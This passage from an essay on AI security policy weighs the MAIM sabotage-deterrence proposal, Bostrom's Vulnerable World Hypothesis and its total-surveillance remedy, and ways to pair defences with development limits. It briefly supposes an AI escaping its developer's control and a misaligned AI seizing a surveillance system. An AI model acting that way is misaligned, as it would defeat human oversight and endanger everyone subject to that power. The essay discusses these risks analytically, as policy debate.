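It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. A missile launch is a distinct event, whereas AI takes over research gradually. Amodei describes self-improvement as a broad spectrum, from routine help with code to models that build their successors unaided. A state could move along it in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. If its rivals set the threshold for attack low to prevent this, they might sabotage an ordinary commercial project.

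Sabotage could escalate, because a government whose data centre loses power may not know whether the attack will stop there, and it may retaliate against the wrong country. Secret sabotage reduces this risk, but a threat deters only people who know about it. Sabotage also may not end a project. The Stuxnet attack damaged Iran's nuclear programme without stopping it, and a developer with backup copies of a model could resume work on other computers.

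MAIM is also hard to combine with defence. It works only if major AI projects stay vulnerable to rival states, so every improvement in a company's security makes the threat of sabotage less credible. The 18,000 issues that Anthropic fixed may have included some that a foreign agency hoped to use. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to keep out terrorists but not great powers, although the same fix may stop both.

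The proposal is more convincing as a warning than as a plan. A government that openly tried to build AI to dominate the world could well provoke an attack, which gives leaders a reason to discuss limits and inspections early. Deterrence does much less to prevent a company from accidentally losing control of its AI, because no one made a decision that a threat could have changed.

### When no defence exists

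Nick Bostrom gave the most general argument against relying on defence in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be due more to luck than to care, since people cannot un-invent a technology.

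His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from simple materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city. Cities could not harden their buildings enough, and emergency services could not repair the damage fast enough.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from acting in secret, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if it greatly harmed them.

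Bostrom considers whether people could avoid developing the technology, but someone would probably discover it eventually. Ensuring that almost nobody wants to use it looks even harder. That leaves much stronger policing and global government. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious.

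Such a surveillance system would need to be almost perfect. If one person in a million wanted to use the easy bomb, there would be about 8,000 attackers in the world. A system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

Total surveillance could be as bad as the danger it is meant to prevent. Whoever controlled the system could identify every opponent and might never lose power. A corrupt official, a hacker or a misaligned AI might take it over. Bostrom takes these dangers seriously, and he doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, only that people should consider what would follow if it were. Buterin's programme of building protective technologies is partly an attempt to avoid the choice between catastrophe and total surveillance, but it can't help against a technology for which no defence exists.

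Bostrom's argument therefore shows that defence could be insufficient in principle, but not that it is insufficient for AI. Most of the cyberattacks described earlier are unlike the easy bomb because people can repair software and restore systems from backups. An engineered pandemic comes closer, since one release could cause enormous harm before a vaccine exists. But clean air, protective equipment and screening make such an attack less likely to succeed, and none of them requires watching people in their homes.

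### What to combine with defence

Few critics would give up defences for these additions. Amodei wants better DNA screening and stronger safeguards as well as slower development. Hendrycks and colleagues include model safeguards among their nonproliferation measures. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that pre-release testing could give defenders useful time, and call export controls on chips a modest intervention.

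Kapoor and Narayanan, Lifland, and Amodei disagree about what must accompany defence because they worry about different failures. Kapoor and Narayanan think the greatest danger is that governments will restrict AI and neglect to protect hospitals. Lifland worries that companies will build an AI that nobody can control, which protecting hospitals would not prevent. Amodei thinks a well-regulated industry can slow down enough without stopping completely.

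These additions can also weaken the defences they are supposed to support. A restriction on open-weight models might have left Hugging Face without the one it used against OpenAI's agents. A careful company that slows down alone may lose the lead it needs to find flaws first. Some combinations avoid these problems. For example, a government could delay a model's general release while giving hospitals' software suppliers early access, and pay for the repairs they find necessary. Other customers would have to wait longer, but defenders would have the model and money for repairs before most attackers could use it.
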